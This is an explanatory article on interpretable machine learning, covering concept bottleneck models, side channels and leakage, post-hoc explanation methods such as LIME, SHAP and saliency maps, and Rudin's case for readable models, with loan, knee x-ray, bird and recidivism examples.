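# Routing an AI system's predictions through a representation that people can read

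## What it means to predict through a readable representation

A predictor in machine learning takes an input, such as an x-ray, and returns an output, such as a grade of arthritis. Most modern predictors are neural networks, which learn from examples how to get from input to output. Their intermediate steps are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. One line of research tries to make an intermediate step readable. The system must first produce a list of named facts about the case, or a paragraph of text, and then compute its answer from that. A person who reads this step would be reading part of the computation that produced the answer, rather than an explanation written afterwards.

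In 2009, researchers built face and animal recognisers that predicted through a readable representation. These fell behind when networks trained directly from pixels to answers became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks, and much of the later work starts from its set-up.

### The two-step form

An ordinary predictor has the form x → y, where x is the input and y is the output. The readable kind has the form x → z → y, where z is a latent, a quantity that the system computes from x and uses to produce y. If all information from x has to pass through z to reach y, then z is a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues write the prediction as f(g(x)). In their medical example, g turns a knee x-ray into scores for things like bone spurs, and f turns those scores into a grade of severity. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues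 (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, state the same condition in terms of probability, requiring that x give no further information about y once z is known.

Ordinary networks also have many latents. A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and people can't read them directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. The two-step design differs in that z is human-visible, meaning that people can read it and are meant to understand it.

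### A loan decision in two steps

Suppose a bank wants a two-step predictor that approves or refuses loans. The first step reads the application and answers yes or no to three questions: does the applicant have a steady income, have they missed a payment in the past two years, and do their debts exceed half a year's income? The second step receives only those three answers, so an eight-row table can list its decision for every possible combination.

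| Steady income | Missed a payment | High debts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |

Suppose the first step answers "yes" to all three questions about an applicant, and the bank refuses her. A loan officer can tell from the answers that she was refused because of the missed payment and the debts together, since she would have been approved with only one of them. The officer also knows that her age and address could have affected the decision only by changing one of the three answers. But the officer can't tell why the first step answered "yes" to the missed payment, and that step may be as opaque as any other neural network.

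Now the officer finds that the missed payment was a clerical error at another bank. He changes the second answer to "no", the second step runs again, and the decision becomes "approve". Changing a latent by hand and letting the model recompute its output is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image and corrects that one value. They note that such a correction changes the value inside the model, not the fact in the world. Setting "high debts" to "no" shows what the predictor would output for an applicant without high debts, but it does not show that paying off her debts would make this applicant more likely to repay a loan.

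### What a side channel changes

Suppose the bank's engineers let the second step receive the raw application as well, so that y = f(z, x). The officer's screen still shows three answers and a decision, but the table no longer describes the predictor. If he corrects the missed payment, the refusal may stand, because the second step can still read the erroneous record in the application. A side channel is any route from input to output that bypasses the human-visible latent. Koh and colleagues gave the side channel as the reason nobody can cleanly correct a single concept in such a model.

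Engineers add side channels because readable lists leave things out, as the three loan statements leave out a wealthy guarantor. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such lists are usually incomplete in practice, and gives the example of an animal classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which extra unlabelled neurons narrow the accuracy gap but part of the prediction no longer depends on anything a person can read.

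Nothing forces the side channel to carry only what the list lacks. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out that the extra neurons can encode the same information as the concepts, and the second step may then use that copy. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much predictions depend on the side channel. They run each case twice, once normally and once with the side channel's content replaced by something that does not depend on the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same. If 940 of 1,000 loan decisions stayed the same, the score would be 0.94. Models that they trained for accuracy alone scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts (the digits themselves) contain everything needed. When they added a training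 penalty for disagreement between the two runs, models with a flexible enough second step learned to do without the side channel on that task.

A second step that only adds up weighted answers is easy to inspect, but it cannot compute a rule such as "exactly one of these two statements is true". Debot and Marra show that a side channel can supply the missing combination, so a simpler and more readable second step may rely more on unreadable inputs. They therefore distinguish between whether people can read the second step's inputs and whether they can follow what it does with them. The loan table has both properties. A large neural network given three plain statements would have only the first, although people could still write out its table by trying every combination of the three.

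### The information limit

With no side channel, two applicants who get the same three answers must get the same decision. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, so the predictor can distinguish at most eight kinds of applicant, however long the form is. In general, the output can depend on the input only through the latent.

Information theory has a general version, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, illustrates this with a playing card: learning that the card is red halves the uncertainty about its suit. The inequality, in the notation used here, is

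I(x; y) ≤ I(x; z), whenever the system computes y from z alone.

The information that z and y together give about x can be added up in two orders, and the total is the same. Starting with z gives I(x; z), and y adds nothing because it can be worked out from z. Starting with y gives I(x; y) plus whatever z adds, which is never negative. I(x; y) therefore cannot exceed I(x; z). For the loan model, I(x; y) is at most three bits, one for each answer.

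The limit also makes checking feasible. Barbiero and colleagues note that a full table of a predictor's behaviour grows exponentially with the number of input features, but that with a bottleneck, the size of the second step's table depends only on the number of concepts. If the loan form had forty yes-or-no boxes, a table from form to decision would need over a trillion rows, compared with eight in the table above.

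The inequality limits how much information passes through z, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels describe the values correctly. Suppose that nearly everyone with a steady income in the bank's old records lived in two districts, and the first step learned to answer "yes" for those districts. The first answer still carries one bit and the table still has eight rows, but the value the officer reads as "steady income" depends on the applicant's address. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) warn that a concept with a familiar name can have a meaning incompatible with the one its reader attaches to it. They add that readability depends on the reader. For example, the word "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

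The limit of eight cases also assumes strict yes-or-no answers. Many real systems pass on graded scores, such as 0.7312, and the extra digits can carry other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a component to predict its concept does not stop it from encoding other things, in the worst case the entire input. Information that a component carries beyond its labelled concept is called leakage.

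### One latent per case, or one for all cases

The three loan answers are a per-input latent, because the system produces them afresh for each applicant. A bank could instead have a system study all its past loans, write a single page of lending guidance, and then decide each new application by reading it together with that page. The page is a shared latent, which the system learns once from all the data and uses for every case.

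With a shared latent, the page limits what passes from the past loans to future decisions. It does not limit what passes from x to y, because the decision step receives the whole application by design. If the page is all the system keeps from the loan records, everything it learned from them is there to read. The equivalent of a side channel here is any route by which the old records shape decisions without appearing on the page, such as a decision step whose internal settings were already tuned on them.

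### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The version with the side channel might refuse an applicant because of her address while a separate program prints "debts too high" beside the decision. If her debts are high, the officer will find the explanation convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls how convincing an explanation is its plausibility, and distinguishes this from faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what produced the output. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge acts on it.

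Neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it shows that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the other tests of faithfulness are all proxies based on different assumptions, and their results can differ across tasks and models.

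Faithfulness does not make a prediction correct either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about language models that explain their own answers. In the clerical error example, "missed a payment" was false of the applicant but did help produce the refusal.

A true bottleneck guarantees that the second step is faithful, because the representation is f's only input. This is the main attraction over post-hoc methods, which explain a prediction with a separate procedure after training. But Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked, and the side-channel results suggest they are right.

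### Three questions for any such system

Sometimes a model's architecture determines whether its predictions depend on the latent alone. When it doesn't, one can cut the suspected side channel, or intervene on the latent and see how the output changes. Espinosa Zarlenga treats intervention as the practical test of whether a model uses its concepts. But Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of the information it uses through a side channel, so passing this test does not rule one out.

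The common way to check whether a latent has its stated meaning is to compare it with labels that people supplied, for example by counting how often "steady income" agrees with the payslips. A poor match is strong evidence that it doesn't, but a good match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent can agree with its labels nearly always and still carry other information.

Predicting through a readable representation can take more work, because somebody may have to label thousands of training examples with concepts, and it can reduce accuracy, because a short list of concepts may omit information that the task needs. The loss of accuracy can be large even in systems designed to predict this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that computes its next word from a sum of concept contributions plus a remainder that no concept accounts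 for. Dropping the remainder guarantees that the model depends entirely on its concepts, but it also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the test's four options scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, and the developers kept the remainder.

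## Explanations produced after the prediction, and the argument for building them in

A bank with an unreadable loan model can get explanations without replacing it, by running a second program that works out which parts of an application mattered. Two of the best-known programs of this kind, LIME and SHAP, only need to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, so they work on almost any model.

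### LIME: a simple formula fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME. It describes a case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It makes many copies of the case with some parts removed, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is a surrogate, a readable stand-in for the black box, and it adds up one coefficient for each part that is present. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise

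Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original. LIME also caps the number of parts in the formula so that a person can read it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses an invented sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. Suppose LIME is explaining the score of a patient with both, and divides a copy's weight by three for each symptom it removes.

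| Fever | Cough | True score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| yes | no | 5 | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| no | yes | 5 | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| no | no | 0 | 1/9 | 4.5 |

The best fit is 4.5 − fever − cough, so according to LIME each symptom lowers this patient's score by 1. That direction is right close to the patient, because the score rises from 2 to 5 if either symptom goes away. The surrogate is far off for the copy with no symptoms, but that copy had little weight. If all four copies had counted equally, the fit would have given each symptom +1. The sign of the explanation therefore depends on how LIME is set to weight the copies, even though the black box is the same.

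Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should contain. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. They also name cases where LIME should fail. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the tint is everywhere. And if a model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME usually draws its copies at random, which makes the explanation uncertain.

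### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

SHAP starts from the model's output when it has no information about the case, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes. In the sickness example, adding fever first takes the score from 0 to 5, and adding cough then takes it from 5 to 2, so fever gets +5 and cough gets −3. In the other order the credits swap. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives each symptom +1. In general, with M features, feature i receives

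φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. These are Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among players.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing the score that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the model's actual output (here 0 + 1 + 1 = 2). An absent feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's credit must not fall. LIME's surrogate breaks the first condition here, since it gives the patient a score of 2.5.

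Calculating SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages over values the feature might have had. A common shortcut treats the features as independent. For a loan model, the average can then include applicants who have no job and a large salary.

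So for the same patient and the same model, LIME can give each symptom −1 while SHAP gives it +1. Both can be right, because LIME describes how the score changes near this case, while SHAP divides up the difference between the score and a baseline. But a doctor who reads "fever: +1" could easily expect the score to fall once the fever is gone, when it would actually rise to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and found that their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that SHAP matches people's intuitions about credit, which bears more on its plausibility than on its faithfulness.

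### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

For images, a common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to a prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. The researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's predictions should change a great deal when they are replaced.

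Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, and so did the coarser maps that GradCAM makes from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network they scrambled. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps. With methods that multiply the gradient by the image itself, people could still make out the bird after several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the prediction had disappeared.

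In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they got over 95% of the shuffled labels right, which a network can only do by memorising. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may well mistake it for an explanation of the prediction.

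*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to pick out that object. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks, and the paper found no reason in such tests to prefer plain gradients. This limits the original finding, since failing on photographs of birds doesn't prove that a method ignores the network everywhere. Still, an engineer debugging a bird classifier can't use a map that looks the same when the classifier is random.

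*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to a new image classifier, whose maps changed substantially. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

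Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on post-hoc explanations when they could have a readable model. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case would be equal to it, and people could use the explanation instead. So any explanation that still leaves the black box necessary must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

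Ribeiro and colleagues agree that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, and they aim instead for faithfulness near one case. The disagreement is about whether partial faithfulness is good enough, and I think that depends on what people do with the explanation.

 LIME's −1 would serve someone deciding which symptom to treat, and mislead someone using it to predict the score of a healthy person.

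An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate it, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. An imitation could then use race in place of age and criminal history and still match the scores. She concludes that the imitation could not establish which features COMPAS uses. This does not show that COMPAS is fair.

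None of this helps unless an accurate readable model exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for one with an algorithm called CORELS, using records from Broward County, Florida. It found this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
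3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues report that such lists are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS also have similar rates of wrongly predicting arrest and of wrongly predicting no arrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. Rudin notes that if clerks mistyped 1% of them, more than half of all forms would contain an error.

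CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The algorithm discards any partial rule list that provably cannot beat the best one so far, so it ends with a certificate that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better on the training data. Without such a certificate, a poor result could mean either that no good short list exists or that the search missed it.

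The list also lets people see rules they may dislike. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but for a woman of the same age only if she has more than three prior offences. Anyone can object to this difference before a court adopts the list.

The example is limited as evidence against neural networks, though. Rudin herself says that COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if published. She adds that experts designed COMPAS and that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence about tasks where neural networks do very well.

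Rudin argues more generally that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that a large set probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis. It fits the outcome of a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on that data, and one won a prize.

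### Images, language and models already in use

Rudin makes her strongest claims about data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of offences. A pixel means nothing by itself, and she accepts that a short list of pixels would not be a readable model. People can read the words in a text, but as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

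For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches from training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the networks they were built from. People can see how the similarities are added up, but a neural network computes them, so someone who sees that two patches matched still doesn't know in what way they are alike.

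Post-hoc tools also have the practical advantage of working on existing models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up posts scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), and most people who saw explanations of both classifiers picked the one that did better on the web pages.

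In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice, so some of the change may come from having a second look, but a jump from 12 to 25 is large. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that one network relied partly on the word "portable" printed on the x-rays it read.

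It is also unclear what makes a model readable. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates several properties that people call interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work out its output, and decomposable if each part makes sense separately. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. The recidivism list is simulatable, but a weighted sum of ten thousand named features is at best decomposable, since nobody could work through it by hand. Even people who use this scheme define its terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output, which is a property of the finished model rather than of how it was trained.

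### Where the readable bottleneck fits

A predictor with a readable bottleneck works in two steps. The first step, the encoder that turns an x-ray into named findings, can be as opaque as any black box. The second step, which makes the prediction from those findings, can be a short rule list or a weighted sum. Rudin's argument applies only to the second step, where the input is the kind of meaningful table that the argument requires. A radiologist who wants to know why the encoder reported a bone spur still has to rely on saliency maps and surrogates, with the weaknesses described above.

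Recent attempts to define interpretability treat it as a relation between a model and a user. For Barbiero and colleagues, a function is interpretable to a person if she can translate its inputs into her own terms, reason from them in her own way, and arrive at the same output. If this works for every input, her reasoning computes the same function as the model, as Rudin argued of perfect explanations. If it works for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, and a LIME surrogate that is accurate near one patient would count as an example. Since nobody can check every raw input, Barbiero and colleagues check only the step from concepts to output, and separately require that the model and the person apply each concept to the same objects.

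*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns this into three conditions. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, the concepts must determine the output, and the rule that combines them must be simple enough for the user to follow. A bottleneck guarantees only the second. The paper goes further than Rudin and claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It reports language models that meet its conditions and match equivalent opaque ones. But the language model described earlier did worse when it had to rely on concepts alone, so the trade-off remains for at least some designs.

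Somebody also has to supply the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the human effort needed to label them as enormous, although some newer systems have language models do part of the work. Other systems learn their concepts without labels, which saves labelling work, but people then have to work out what each concept stands for after training.

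## Models that predict named concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, the first step, g, scores a fixed list of named concepts, and the second step, f, predicts the answer from those scores. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match people's labels for that concept. Every training example therefore needs an input x, an answer y and a set of concept labels c. New cases need no concept labels, because g predicts them.

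### Three ways to train the two steps

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A concept bottleneck model has one loss, L_Y, for the final answer and another, L_C, that adds up the errors on all the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In the formulas, Σ means a sum over the training examples.

Independent training fits the two steps separately, and f learns from the true concept labels:

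f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y), and g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c).

In the loan example, f would learn from what applicants' payslips and payment records show. But once the bank uses the predictor, f receives g's predictions, which contain errors that weren't in f's training data.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then trains f on g's outputs:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

If g is often wrong about who has a steady income, f can learn to give that answer less weight. But when a loan officer corrects the answer, f still gives it the low weight it learned from g's errors.

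Joint training fits both steps at once:

f and g minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) ].

Errors in the final answer now change g as well, so its "steady income" score may move away from what the payslips show if that improves the lending decisions. The number λ sets how much weight the concept labels get in training. A very large λ gives roughly the sequential model, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose neurons are not trained to match their names.

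### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to predict the severity of knee osteoarthritis, graded from 0 to 3, in 36,369 examples from a study of the disease. The model used ten graded concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. The second task used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wing is black. The labels for individual photographs were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the majority label for each concept.

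They compared these models with an ordinary network and with a version of it that also learned to predict the concepts but did not have to use them for its answer. The knee column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical error in grades, with large errors counting more.

| Model | Knee x-rays: error in grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
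| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, also trained on concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and two of the three versions beat the ordinary network. Much of that gain may come from the extra labels, since the ordinary network improved almost as much when it also learned the concepts. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy. The joint model made 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs than the ordinary network, and 3.7 more than the ordinary network trained on the same concept labels. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the joint model but generous for the other two.

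The models predicted the concepts themselves well. The joint bird model got about 3% of them wrong, or three to four of the 112 per photograph. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, got 9% wrong on the ordinary network. So if an engineer knows in advance which concepts people will want to read, training the network on them works better than trying to recover them from its activations later.

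Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. On the knee task, the sequential model did as well with about a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. They looked at the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible model, and found that with enough training data

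(excess error with bottleneck) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input features, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 features and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answers, the bound is about 0.18. A bottleneck therefore helps most when a few cleanly defined concepts summarise a large input. The bound assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on, which is plausible for the knees but not for most tasks.

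Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading cues. They cut out the birds and, in the training photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. In the test photographs, they reassigned the backgrounds. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the joint model was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not give this protection.

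### Correcting the concepts by hand

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always supplies the labelled value. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, which they had chosen using separate data.

A person who can see the colour of a bird's wing can answer several yes-or-no questions at once, so correcting one label at a time would make little sense. According to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the 112 labels come from 28 properties such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues corrected related labels together, choosing the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially only after several groups had been corrected, partly because many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question.

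The effect of corrections depended on the training method. On the knee data, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best of the three once the expert had corrected all ten concepts. This is consistent with its training, since f had learned from true values and was now receiving them. The researchers also trained a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01, so the concept labels had little effect on training. Giving this model the true values made its predictions slightly worse, which suggests that f had come to rely on scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

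When the researchers replaced the small neural network they had used for f on the knee data with a weighted sum, the model was about as accurate as before but gained less from corrections. They could not explain this. It is a drawback for the approach because a weighted sum is the kind of second step that people can follow most easily.

The other complication is that f received unbounded scores rather than probabilities in the sequential and joint bird models, so no obvious number meant "true". To represent "true", the researchers used a value near the top of the range seen in training. When they trained a joint model whose f received probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without any corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

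These simulations probably overstate how much corrections would help in practice. Real experts make mistakes. The bird labels also describe a species rather than the bird in the photograph, so correcting all the visible attributes gives f something close to the standard description of the right species. In the knee task, the expert supplies findings that radiologists use to assign the grade, and these already contain much of the answer.

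### Who supplies the concepts

The bird dataset needs 112 labels for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million labels. Medical labels can also require scarce expertise. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a set of chest x-rays with 13 concepts. Anyone can see whether the patient has a support device, but labeling some of the other concepts requires a nurse or a physician, and labeling others requires a radiologist.

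In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that obtaining concepts remains one of the main difficulties. They separate choosing concepts from detecting them in the data. A language model can help with either task. An engineer can ask it which features distinguish a sparrow from a finch, and can ask a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, whether each feature appears in a photograph.

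Many of these systems use CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. The closer a photograph's numbers are to those for "black wings", the higher its score for that concept. Other systems use a detector that also draws a box around the part of the image where it found the concept, which lets engineers filter out doubtful detections.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested how good such labels are. They compared three systems of this kind on three datasets with expert labels, and gave every system the experts' own list of concepts, so any disagreement came from the labelling rather than a poor choice of concepts. For a concept such as "necktie", their measure is in effect the chance that the model gives a higher score to a photograph with a necktie than to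 one without. They used this instead of plain accuracy because, if only 1% of photographs contain a necktie, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, but it would get only 50% on their measure.

On some tasks, the labels from vision-language models differed noticeably from the experts' labels. The systems could still predict the final answer correctly from poor concepts, and Debole and colleagues found no strong relationship between accuracy on the task and the quality of the concepts. They give the example of a model that wrongly detects a necktie on a celebrity and uses it to classify the person as male. An engineer who checks only the final accuracy would miss the false explanation when the answer is right.

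Their experiment also leaves out errors in the choice of concepts. People often use these systems because no expert list exists, and a language model then has to propose the concepts too. Its list can include things that no photograph shows, such as "spicy" and "loud", which are examples from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

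One response is to treat machine-made labels as uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate how reliable a language model's concept labels are and use those estimates during training. This can limit the damage from doubtful labels, but it cannot add a concept missing from the list.

### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Concepts chosen in advance may not help with the task, or the model may be unable to learn them from the available data. De Santis and colleagues therefore start with an image classifier that already works and look for the concepts it has learned. They call the result a mechanistic concept bottleneck model, or M-CBM.

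The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations to get a dictionary of unnamed features. They discard rarely active features, as long as this barely hurts the classifier's performance. For each remaining feature, they show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. They don't allow class names, since a concept called "sparrow" would explain nothing in a bird classifier. They then merge names that mean nearly the same thing.

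GPT-4.1 looks at up to 1,000 images per concept, 25 at a time, and marks whether the named concept is present in each. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks instead of using the features themselves as the bottleneck, because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. They then train a second step that predicts the class from a weighted sum of a few concepts. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, the new layer learns to detect the named concept and may lose what made the feature useful.

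This procedure makes the concepts match their names more closely, but it moves the M-CBM further from the original classifier. An M-CBM used to explain that classifier would be another post-hoc surrogate, with the weaknesses described earlier, whereas one that replaces the classifier is a two-step predictor. GPT-4.1 also labels the test images, so the M-CBM's reported concept accuracy measures its agreement with GPT-4.1, which may be wrong.

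Comparing such models by accuracy alone can mislead. A model that adds up small contributions from hundreds of concepts may be very accurate, but a reader who sees the five largest learns little about why it gave its answer. Using more concepts also creates more opportunities for leakage to improve accuracy. De Santis and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of concepts contributing to a decision, and report that M-CBMs were consistently more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models across a range of datasets. This supports their view that a trained network is a better source of useful concepts than a list written beforehand, at least when the explanation has to be short.

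### Adding a concept layer to a language model

Text classifiers can use the same design. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier system in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in each text and a weighted sum of those labels gives the answer. With 100 concepts and 500,000 texts, that would take 50 million labels. Its own method trains a layer inside the language model in which each neuron stands for a concept. This method doesn't need concept labels from GPT-4, and the paper reports that it works on datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

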